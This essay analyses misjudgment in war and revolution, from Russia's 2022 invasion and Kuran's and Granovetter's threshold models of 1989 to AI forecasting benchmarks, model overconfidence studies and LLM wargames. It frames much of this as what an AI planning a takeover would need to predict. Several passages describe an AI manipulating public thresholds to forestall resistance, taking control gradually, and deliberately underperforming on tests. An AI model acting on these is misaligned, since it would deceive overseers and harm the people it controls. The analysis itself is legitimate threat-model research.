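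Western analysts had nothing to fear from Putin and still expected a quick Russian victory. This is strong evidence that fear of him was not the main cause of Russia's misjudgment, but the Russian and Western forecasts were not fully independent because both relied on the reputation of Russia's reformed army.

Ideology faces a similar objection as an explanation for the misjudgment, since some Western analysts who did not share Putin's politics also thought Ukrainian identity was weak. Putin's belief that Ukrainians and Russians shared one civilisation did make it natural to expect resistance to end when the government in Kyiv fell. But ideology more convincingly explains what Russia wanted and why its planners did not question the FSB's assessment.

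Russia may also have feared a future shift in power, one of Fearon's causes of war. Ukraine doubled its number of artillery battalions between 2014 and 2019, NATO countries were training its troops, and its navy expected its first battalion of new anti-ship missiles in April 2022. If the Russian government expected Ukraine to keep getting stronger, it might have attacked even if it had judged its chances accurately. That could help explain the timing, but not the ten-day timetable or the 40,000 reservists. Zabrodskyi and colleagues instead stress that the Kremlin, having watched how other countries reacted to its troop build-up in spring 2021, was confident it could invade without much foreign interference. The two motives are compatible, because a government worried about the future would be more willing to fight if it also expected little interference.

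An AI could make the same errors where they do not depend on human rank, such as assuming that peacetime opinions predict wartime behaviour, or keeping a plan so secret that no outsider can criticise it. Fear of a superior and a single ruler's power to ignore advice come from human hierarchy and should affect an AI less, unless it relied on human helpers or other AI systems with reasons to tell it what it wanted to hear.

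### What the fighting taught the two sides

If fighting shows both sides who is stronger, as Blainey held, Russia and Ukraine had been learning their relative strength since 2014. Russia gained no significant ground in the Donbas after early 2015, which Cohen and O'Brien attribute mainly to improvements in Ukraine's army. Other analysts thought Russia was deliberately keeping the conflict at a low level. Limited fighting fits both explanations, because it can be hard to tell an army that is holding back from one that cannot advance.

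Full-scale war taught Russia more about Ukraine's strength. Within three days Russian commanders could see that their plan had failed, and within six weeks they had given up on Kyiv and concentrated on the Donbas. But armies can also mislead each other in battle. After Russia bombed hangars at Ukrainian airfields, Ukrainians photographed the damage, printed the photographs on sheets and sheltered aircraft under them, so that Russia would go on counting the sites as destroyed.

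The two sides' relative power also kept changing, so an estimate that was right in March could be badly wrong by June and wrong again by autumn. Ukraine matched Russia's artillery for the first month and a half, but by June it was short of ammunition and Russia was firing ten times as much. Longer-range weapons then let Ukraine threaten Russian supply lines, and later in 2022 it retook Kherson and much of the area around Kharkiv.

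In 2023 Ukraine attacked in the south and advanced an average of only 90 metres a day at the peak of its offensive, according to CSIS's *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine*. Ukraine's own planning was partly at fault. *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine’s Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (2024) describes how Ukraine put mostly new troops in the lead and spread its equipment over several lines of attack. Kofman found in *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023* (2024) that Russia's forces had become better at defending but kept making costly counterattacks.

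Russia then went on the offensive, and between January 2024 and mid-2025 it gained about 5,000 square kilometres, less than 1% of Ukraine. Jones and McCabe (2025) give this figure in *Russia's Battlefield Woes in Ukraine*, which argues against policymakers and experts who thought that Russia held "all the cards". After more than three years of full-scale war, informed observers still disagreed about which side was stronger. The war was still going on in the summer of 2026, and CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* describes Ukrainian drones and missiles hitting Moscow and St Petersburg.

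Blainey could answer that the war continues because the two governments still disagree about their relative strength. But one can say that about any unfinished war, so the claim is weak without separate evidence of what each government believes. They may by now agree that neither can win soon and keep fighting because neither trusts the other's promises. Strachan suggests that wars also continue because the people in them usually hope that something in the next six months or so, such as a new ally or the other side's collapse, will end the fighting. Battles also reveal some kinds of strength faster than others. The fight at Hostomel showed almost at once that Ukraine's army would resist, but four years of war had not shown which society would give up first.

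## Why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone

Russia's surveys of Ukrainian opinion did not show how Ukrainians would act once an invasion began, and better planners might have noticed this. The collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 raises a harder problem. Almost nobody foresaw it, including the secret police who watched the population and many of the people who went on to march. An AI with better data could avoid such a surprise if poor data caused it, but even an excellent observer could be wrong if the cause was the way people decide together.

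### Who was surprised

In January 1989 the East German leader, Erich Honecker, said the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years if the reasons for it remained. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2013) traces his confidence to the respectful welcome West Germany gave him in 1987. On 9 October 70,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig, and on 4 November 500,000 gathered in Berlin, according to the German journal APuZ (2019). The Wall opened on 9 November.

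The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now out of Never* (1991) that the revolutions surprised leaders, participants, victims and observers. *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It), which summarizes his article, lists academics, diplomats, journalists and professional futurists among those who did not foresee them. The historian Gale Stokes says in *Why did the revolutions of 1989 happen so fast?* that change was almost unimaginable until June or July 1989.

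Kuran also asked the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, to survey East Germans in February and March 1990 on whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. About 76% said that it had completely surprised them, 18% that they had expected it but not so fast, and only 5% that they had expected it. Kuran cites psychology experiments showing that people tend to remember having foreseen things they did not, so the true share of surprised people may have been even higher. However, someone who had expected a violent revolution could also have answered no.

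More West Germans expected reunification in 1989 than earlier in the decade, but they were still a minority. In a 1989 survey reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, 23% expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future, 33% did not and 44% were unsure. Six years earlier, 7% had expected it and 60% had not. Germany reunified in October 1990.

### Loyalty as a performance

Kuran's explanation starts from the difference between what people want and what they publicly say they want. He uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wishes under social pressure. Hiding an opinion brings feelings such as shame or resentment. Voicing it can bring punishment, but the risk falls as more people speak out. Each person therefore has a threshold, a size of opposition at which joining becomes easier than continuing to pretend.

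Communist governments punished opponents, but they also benefited when citizens pretended to support them. To prove their loyalty, citizens denounced dissidents they privately admired, which led other citizens to think they were alone in their doubts. Governments did little to correct this impression. One Czechoslovak bulletin of opinion research warned pollsters not to show it even to their friends.

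Both the rulers and the people who wanted to be rid of them therefore overrated the rulers' strength. This shared mistake helped keep the peace for decades. People had good reasons for caution besides the pretence, since Soviet-backed governments had crushed earlier uprisings in Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Berlin.

Kuran had published the theory in April 1989, before the revolutions that made it famous. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used it to explain the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions, and noted that Iran's had surprised the CIA, the KGB and even its leader, Ayatollah Khomeini. The article predicted that some governments that looked unshakeable would fall without warning, but it did not forecast that Eastern Europe was next. This makes its prediction harder to test.

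### How one person can change what a hundred do

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already worked out mathematically how such a movement spreads. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. The paper applies the idea to strikes, voting, migration and leaving a dull lecture, but its main example is a riot.

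Imagine 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one will riot if one other person does, one if two others do, and so on up to a person who will riot only if the other 99 do. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

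The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share rioting at step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. What matters is where the thresholds lie along the way, so an average can even point in the wrong direction. If one person has threshold 0 and the other 99 all have threshold 2, the average is just under 2 and still only one person riots. Eastern Europe may have looked something like that in Kuran's account, with a handful of visible dissidents and a great many people who were nearly ready to join them.

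This can happen without an artificial gap in the thresholds. Granovetter also gives 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and then varies the standard deviation. As the standard deviation increases to 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about 6. Just past 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100.

Suppose that the true standard deviation is 12, and that an observer estimates each person's threshold with a random error whose standard deviation is 5. The errors average out to zero, so the observer gets the average threshold right. But the errors also make the estimates more spread out than the real thresholds, with a standard deviation of √(12² + 5²) = 13. An observer who takes the estimates at face value will predict a riot of about 100 people when only four will riot. Correcting for the errors helps only if the observer knows their size accurately. If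 it believed that the standard deviation of its errors was 4, it would put the standard deviation of the thresholds at about 12.4 and still predict a general riot.

Most crowds are far from such a tipping point. If the true standard deviation were 5, the same errors would lead the observer to estimate 7 and still correctly predict that nobody riots. Forecasts of calm are therefore nearly always right, which may be why the experts of 1988 came to trust them.

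### Who turns up, and who talks to whom

Even knowing everyone's threshold exactly would sometimes not be enough to predict what happens. Granovetter imagines a city whose thresholds are evenly spread, like those in the square where everybody rioted, and a crowd of 100 people who gather there at random. The chance that the crowd contains nobody with threshold 0 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, in which case nobody riots. The chance that it contains exactly one such person and nobody with threshold 1 is about 14%. So roughly half of these crowds produce at most one rioter, although they all come from the same city.

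An observer who knew the city perfectly could give the right odds and still not know what the next crowd would do. With many separate crowds, the observer could predict the overall result much better, since about half would fizzle out each time. The 1965 riot in the Watts district of Los Angeles, for instance, consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents. That advantage disappears if the crowds watch each other. In 1989 success in one country encouraged protesters in the next, and each revolution took less time than the one before.

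Friendships also affect how far a riot spreads. When Granovetter's team simulated crowds in which people gave more weight to their friends' behaviour than to strangers', the evenly spread crowd usually produced one rioter instead of 100. The crowd with the gap was more stable and rarely had more than five or ten rioters.

People can also overcome a gap in thresholds by talking. In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, two people have threshold 2. If they only watch, each waits for the other. If they talk and trust each other, they can step forward together, and each then sees two other rioters. The person with threshold 3 then joins, and the rest of the crowd follows. Granovetter's result therefore depends partly on the assumption that people don't make plans together. Without that assumption, the outcome depends less on any one person's threshold, but an observer also has to find out who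 trusts whom.

In East Germany this kind of trust grew slowly and in public. The Wilson Quarterly's *Before the Fall* describes the Monday meetings at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, where people waiting for permission to emigrate mixed with environmentalists and conscientious objectors. Attendance had reached 600 by February 1988. Twenty months later, 70,000 people marched in the city. Opp, Voss and Gern stress in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995) that no group had organised the gathering.

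### Whether people know their own thresholds

A person's threshold is a prediction of what they would do in a situation that may never have arisen, though both models treat it as a fact that an observer could in principle discover. A Leipzig factory worker in 1988 had no reason to decide how many marchers it would take for them to join, and might sincerely have given a wrong answer if asked. Kuran counts the participants themselves among those who misjudged the chance of a successful uprising.

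Karl-Dieter Opp, a sociologist who analysed surveys from 1990, concludes that East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. That seems to conflict with Kuran's view that the population thought its government invincible. Both could be true if the early marchers were unusually hopeful. The respondents also knew by then that the revolution had succeeded, so they may have remembered being more hopeful than they were.

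If people do not know how they will act, observers cannot learn it from any record of what they say or write. This is the best reason to think that human coordination is partly unpredictable, even in principle. The argument is incomplete, because other people can sometimes predict our actions better than we can from what we did last time. But they need a past situation that resembles the new one.

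### The Hong Kong march of 2016

Threshold models usually assume that a larger crowd attracts more people. Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Protests as Strategic Games*, an experiment on the 1 July 2016 march in Hong Kong, an annual march for democracy. The researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to march and how many others they thought would go, and paid for accurate guesses. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen group the true share of surveyed students who planned to go, and asked for new guesses. Afterwards they asked all the students whether they had gone.

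Some students had guessed too high and others too low, and the information moved both groups' estimates closer to the truth. Contrary to what threshold models predict, students who learned that more people were going than they had thought became less likely to march, and those who learned that fewer were going became more likely to. One explanation is that each marcher seems to matter less when many others turn up, so people leave the marching to them.

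Because the people who received the information were chosen at random, this is good evidence about that march, but it is weaker evidence about a revolution. The march was a regular event with little risk to students, whereas in Leipzig a larger crowd protected its members from arrest. Some students may also have followed the crowd without this showing in the average effect.

The experiment's result is still a problem for anyone trying to predict or steer a population, because the direction of the effect can differ from one protest to another. An AI that spread word that few people would resist might discourage people who join when others do, but bring out people like the Hong Kong students. Turnout may be easier to predict, though, where people behave like those students. If fewer march than expected, others join, and if more do, some stay at home, so departures from the expected turnout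 partly cancel instead of growing.

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people hear it and change what they do. An AI could avoid this by keeping its forecast secret, but then it could not use the forecast to persuade anyone.

### What an AI could learn from private messages

The East German secret police had informers throughout the country, but it could not know what everyone thought. An AI with access to most people's messages would come closer, which might make revolutions much easier to predict. In a conversation published by Persuasion, Kuran says that observers would have had no trouble foreseeing these upheavals if people's preferences "were written on their foreheads".

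Such an AI would probably have noticed in 1988 that support for the East European governments was thin, and would have done better than nearly all the experts. It would largely solve the problem of hidden preferences, but Granovetter's crowds surprise people even though nobody in them is hiding anything. To predict what such a crowd will do near its tipping point, the AI would need to know people's thresholds for joining almost exactly, and it would have to infer them from messages about other matters.

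People also change what they write when they think someone is reading. Once a conflict with an AI had begun, they might hide their real views in private messages, as East Europeans had in public, or meet in person instead. The AI's best data would then come from before the conflict, when people had hardly considered whether to resist it.

An AI would also have little practice at predicting revolutions. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports computer simulations of Kuran's theory, which tries to explain why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare. An AI could run millions of such simulations, but the results would depend on the thresholds someone had put in. The paper treats institutions as stable sets of expectations, and no AI takeover has ever tested people's expectations about one.

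### Changing the crowd instead of predicting it

An AI might not need to predict people if it could influence them. In the bell-curve crowd with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 13, practically everyone ends up rioting. If each person's threshold were five points higher, the riot would stop at one or two people. The AI would not have to know which individuals mattered, because a small increase in everyone's threshold would move the crowd away from its tipping point.

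This is a stronger reply than the one about private messages, because it requires only a rough intervention instead of a very precise measurement. The communist governments had done something similar for forty years, with propaganda that made people feel alone in their discontent, and open opposition stayed small. But the propaganda also deprived the rulers of honest information about how much support they had left. An AI that could read private messages would be less likely to lack that information.

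Human leaders can push in the other direction, because lowering everyone's threshold by a few points can start a movement as easily as raising it can stop one. Attempts at influence can also backfire, as in Czechoslovakia in 1989, when small concessions by the government encouraged protesters to demand more. An AI would be better off if it could influence public opinion for years without anyone objecting, but much worse off if people discovered the campaign and took it as a reason to resist.

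### Was 1989 really unpredictable?

Some people expected communism to fail. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in a 1969 book whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and the sociologist Randall Collins argued in the 1980s that it had overextended itself and would decline over the coming decades. Stokes recalls in the *Scholar Interviews* from Making the History of 1989 that at least a few specialists felt a new pluralism emerging, although officials remained very sceptical. New protest movements had been growing in Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Germany since 1986. The historian Charles Maier's *What have we learned since 1989* lists the failure to foresee the collapse only as an "alleged" error of social scientists.

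Threshold models may also give crowds too much credit. *Demise of the Soviet Bloc* attributes the events of 1989 partly to sweeping changes in Soviet policy, though millions of ordinary people still had to overcome their fears. Once East Europeans no longer expected the Soviet Union to send tanks, their thresholds for joining protests would have fallen everywhere at once. Even without reading citizens' messages, an observer who understood Moscow's intentions could have seen that the danger to these governments had grown.

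These objections show that an observer could have known the governments were weak, but not that anyone could have predicted the season in which they would fall. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, invites critics to refute him with a theory that accurately predicts future revolutions, including their timing. Amalrik's prediction of the Soviet Union's collapse was seven years early, and he had expected a war with China to cause it. The French sociologist François Chazel also partly accepts the case for unpredictability, because it remains too uncertain whether people will mobilise.

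An AI planning a takeover attempt would choose the date itself, so it would need to predict how people would respond to its actions rather than when they would rise up spontaneously. An open attack would be a shock that everyone saw, and might lower people's thresholds for resisting so far that general resistance became easy to foresee. Blocked communications or a quick surrender by governments might instead raise those thresholds so far that little resistance followed. The outcome would be hardest to predict if the AI took control gradually, because each step might look too small for anyone to resist alone, and people would have little idea how many others were ready to object.

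## How well AI systems predict events and their own success

An AI planning a takeover attempt would need to predict what people would do and whether its own plans would work. Researchers have tested AI systems on both kinds of forecast, though with much easier questions. In 2026 the best systems roughly caught up with skilled human forecasters at predicting events. There is less evidence on how well AI systems know their own abilities, and the results are less favourable.

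To judge its chance of winning a conflict accurately, an AI would need to predict both events and its own success well. Suppose it can win only if its computer intrusions succeed and governments then fail to regain control. If the true chances are 0.6 and 0.5, its chance of winning is 0.3. If the AI estimated the second chance correctly but put the first at 0.9, it would think its chance of winning was 0.45.

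### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one forecasting system, gives a representative question: would people widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025? A forecaster who answers 10% scores 0.1² = 0.01 if this does not happen and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does. If the true chance is 10%, that forecaster will score 0.09 on average, while answering 0% would score 0.10 and answering 30% would score 0.13. Lower scores are better, so forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe.

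If p is the true chance of an event and f is the forecast, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part comes from the event's own uncertainty, so nobody can remove it. Only the second part depends on skill, and it is small for moderate errors. An error of ten percentage points adds just 0.01 to the score. But in the bargaining model, an error of that size would be enough to rule out a deal if the two sides expected combined losses from fighting of only 0.07 of the stake.

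Two forecasters can have the same Brier score and make very different forecasts. If each event in a series has a true chance of 50%, a forecaster who always says 70% and one who always says 30% will both average 0.29. An AI as accurate as the best humans might therefore disagree with them about a particular war.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, compared 17 language models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a model cannot have seen the answers in training, because the questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

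Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from regularly updated data, such as records of armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, many of them about one-off events. Entrants in the main competition may use search tools, extra data and several models at once.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best AI by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. If the superforecasters had given the true probability of every event, the AI's forecasts would typically have been off by about 13 percentage points. The institute expected AI to match superforecasters in November 2026, but thought it could happen at any time from January 2026 to November 2027.

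*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were too. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which no AI had done before. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the questions that software writes from data. The institute considers these results stronger evidence that AI has matched the superforecasters than that it has surpassed them.

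The human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered the questions on one day in July 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then, and the institute adjusts for the difference in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and has planned a new human round.

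Every forecaster in the main competition sees the market's estimate, which is a more serious problem for judging an AI in a conflict. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on a forecasting forum, compared 527 entries with the market price they were shown. After allowing for the number of comparisons, 442 were less accurate than the price and none was demonstrably more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

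Dominus also compared the institute's own baseline models with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points and a perfect forecaster earns 100, they typically scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it. Repeating the price would have earned 71, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The baseline models lacked the tools that other entrants may use, so the best systems could probably score higher than 52 without the price. But an AI judging whether a population would resist it would have no market price to look up unless people had been openly betting on that question.

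### The Metaculus tournaments

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The questions included whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and what Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning system, and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

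The cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the best available. Metaculus runs a separate series in which a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as the ten best bots, which are AI systems that forecast without human help. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the humans did better:

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Was the human lead statistically significant? |
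|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement for a year and then nearly closed the gap. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. These results are more consistent with the cup's results than they seem. Hundreds of people and machines entered the cup, so first place depended partly on luck, and few of the human entrants were as good as the professionals.

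Adding more bots did not help much. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the ten best. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself might gain even less from asking them all, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

### Which questions machines answer well

AI systems forecast best when the task depends on gathering a lot of information and working out how often similar things have happened. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, used to doubt that AI could compete with the best humans on politics, but in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he has changed his mind. He describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He also finds that the systems sometimes misapply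 probability, give too much weight to their own reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

Developers can also give an AI only the information available before a past event, ask for a forecast, and repeat this with different instructions until the forecasts improve. People can't practice on the same event this way because they can't forget the outcome. But the method requires past events similar to the one being forecast, and there is no record of AI takeover attempts to use.

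In the spring tournament, the bots beat the professionals on questions that asked for a number, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. They did slightly worse on yes-or-no questions and worse still on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns against relying on these differences because only 21 numeric questions and nine multiple-choice questions were scored.

AI forecasts of the distant future remain largely untested, because the cup covers about four months and competent AI forecasters are new. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks humans still have better judgment when forecasting years ahead. If he is right, an AI would predict the first weeks of a long war better than how it would end.

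Conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, matter most for a conflict. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before the post, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts consulted for the post thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess how it compared with an ordinary intelligent person.

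A correct answer to a conditional question can still mislead someone deciding what to do. Suppose attacks succeed 80% of the time against unprepared defenders and 20% of the time against prepared ones, and that defenders are prepared half the time. If past attackers usually knew whether the defenders were prepared, nine out of ten attacks might have been against unprepared defenders. Attackers would then have won 74% of the time. An AI that could not tell whether its opponents were prepared would have a 50% chance of winning, but might estimate its chance at 74% from the record of past attacks.

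### How much better than humans a forecaster could be

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not greatly outdo trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In their view, much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance in the events themselves, and skilled humans are already close to the limit. For example, if an event has a true chance of 30%, a perfect forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better) and a human who says 40% averages 0.22, so AI could improve on the human's score by at most 0.01.

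The 2026 scores only weakly support this claim. The best machines have matched the best humans without clearly passing them, but machines on their way to becoming much better would also have to match humans first, and the bots' improvement over the last year shows no sign of a limit at the human level. A few more years of scores would be a much better test, especially on questions with no market price to consult.

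Some evidence suggests that new information matters more than better reasoning. On the market questions in ForecastBench, the market's price on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.077 (lower is better), while the price from ten days earlier, which forecasters saw, scored 0.084. Ten days of news improved the score by nearly half as much as the lead that the Forecasting Research Institute had equated with a year of AI progress. That lead was measured on a different set of questions, so the comparison is rough. But if it is approximately right, an excellent forecaster with outdated information could easily do worse than a good one with current information.

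Other evidence suggests that humans have not reached the limit of how well events can be predicted. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. What looks like chance to one forecaster may therefore be predictable to another. One of Preseen's developers also turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which would be hard if market prices already reflected everything that anyone could know. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, an extreme case among a great many traders, and some of it was probably luck.

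If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a much smarter AI would still be unable to foresee the outcome of many conflicts. It need not be overconfident, though, because a well-calibrated forecaster gives moderate odds on events that depend on chance. An AI that did so would see a takeover attempt as a gamble, but it might still be poorly calibrated about its own part in the attempt.

### Whether models know what they can do

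*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can predict which tasks they will get right. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families were given 1,140 short programming problems. For each problem, a model first estimated its chance of writing a correct program in one attempt, then separately tried to write it. The instructions said that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a very costly mistake.

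All the models were overconfident, meaning they succeeded less often than they had predicted. Most could still distinguish somewhat between problems they could and could not solve. A model can do this perfectly and still be overconfident. For example, if half the problems are too hard for a model, and it gives itself a 95% chance on each problem it can solve and 80% on each one it can't, its average estimate is 87.5% but its success rate is 50%.

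More capable models were not generally better at this. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones and seemed better at telling the two kinds of problem apart, but the researchers found no such trend among the GPT or Llama models. The newest systems they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, and they warn that calibration could improve rapidly. No people took part in the experiment, so it does not show that models are worse than people. Barkan and colleagues cite research by Cash and colleagues in which language models judged their own performance on trivia and drawings about as well as humans did, or better.

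The researchers switched off the models' private reasoning, because a model that reasons before it answers could solve a short problem and then report that it can. This may have made the models look worse than they would in normal use.

### Whether they learn from failure

In a second experiment, models received nine offers of programming work, one after another. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Each problem had an even chance of being one the model could solve, so on average a model would earn nothing by accepting every offer and $4.50 by accepting only those it could solve. The models saw the results of their earlier attempts and were instructed to treat any failure as a sign that they had been overconfident.

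Some models learned, especially the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, but all remained overconfident. After failing about half the problems, they still predicted on average that they would succeed more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and made almost no profit. The models that earned more did so mostly by accepting fewer offers, and became only slightly better at recognising which problems they could solve. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers by the fifth one, which is the right share, although its stated confidence had fallen only a little.

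The models' choices were close to rational given their own estimates. The models were also risk-averse, so they turned down some offers that they thought slightly favourable. Their losses came mainly from overestimating their chance of success. An AI like this would not attack recklessly given its own estimates, but it would overestimate its chance of winning. In the bargaining model, that widens the gap between the two sides' estimates. Risk aversion would partly offset this, since a cautious AI would accept a smaller certain share to avoid a gamble.

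The third experiment used longer tasks, in which a model had up to 70 steps to repair a fault in a real software project. After each step, the model estimated its chance of succeeding. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

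Overconfidence about single steps compounds over a long plan. If a takeover attempt needs ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success and no second tries, it has about an 11% chance of succeeding. An AI that estimated 90% for each step would put that chance at about 35%.

Poor self-knowledge would also make it harder for an AI to hide its strength. Suppose an AI wants to score 50% on a test, believes it could score 90%, and could really score 60%. It would try on five problems out of nine and deliberately fail the rest. It would then score about 33%, well below its target, which might make testers suspicious. Barkan and colleagues think current models would make errors of this kind large enough to detect.

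### From short tests to a real conflict

Every result on predicting events comes from forecasters who cannot influence the outcome. A bot's estimate of the price of oil does not change the price. Human opponents would watch what an AI did and change their plans, so the AI's forecast would have to account for how they would react to the actions it took because of that forecast.

The tournaments also reward a good average over hundreds of questions. An AI considering a takeover might get only one attempt, and being right about the odds in general would not protect it if that attempt failed. Relying on a good record could still be wise, but only if the record covered similar questions. Doing well on elections and oil prices is only indirect evidence that an AI could predict whether soldiers would obey an order that nobody had ever given them.

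The experiments on self-knowledge use tasks that give a clear result, usually within minutes or hours, such as writing a program that must pass tests. If a test wrongly rejects a good program, the model will look overconfident when it was right, but researchers can find such mistakes. In a conflict, an AI might not know for months whether a step had worked. It could believe that it had disabled a government's communications when officials had only stopped using the channels it was watching. The models that learned from their nine offers did so because someone told them the truth after every attempt, whereas an opponent would have good reason to lie.

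## How AI systems judge opponents in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have had language models play the leaders of rival countries in wargames to test how the models deal with opponents who react to them. Many of these games end in escalation, but escalation alone is weak evidence of misjudgment. A player may escalate because it overrates its own strength or underrates the other side's resolve (how much that side will risk and bear). It may also judge both correctly and escalate anyway, perhaps because the rules reward it. Mutual optimism requires a mistake about strength or resolve, so escalation without such a mistake is not evidence of it.

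### The wargames of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight countries interacting over 14 turns, with the same model running all eight in each game. Each turn, a country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in games that began with a peaceful world, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation, often suddenly, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

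Some of the models' written reasons concerned deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Those reasons may have rested on a misreading of the other countries, but nobody can check because the models did not have to predict what those countries would do.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate such teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so by this measure the more capable models were no closer to people. Expert teams that began with de-escalation turned aggressive in the second half of the game 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and about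 85% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

The researchers had scripted China's behaviour in the second half so that it either sought to escalate or tried to keep things as they were, whatever the players had done earlier. The experts and all three models responded differently to the two versions, so the models could use a description of an opponent's aims, though they did not have to work those aims out for themselves.

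The experiment is more useful as a test of whether models can predict people, since the models were told to simulate human teams accurately. Their simulated players rarely disagreed with each other, and the models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. An AI with this flaw would misjudge human resolve, because it would expect much the same response from very different governments. But these models are now old, and the researchers expected more capable ones to simulate discussions better.

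### Predicting the other side's next move

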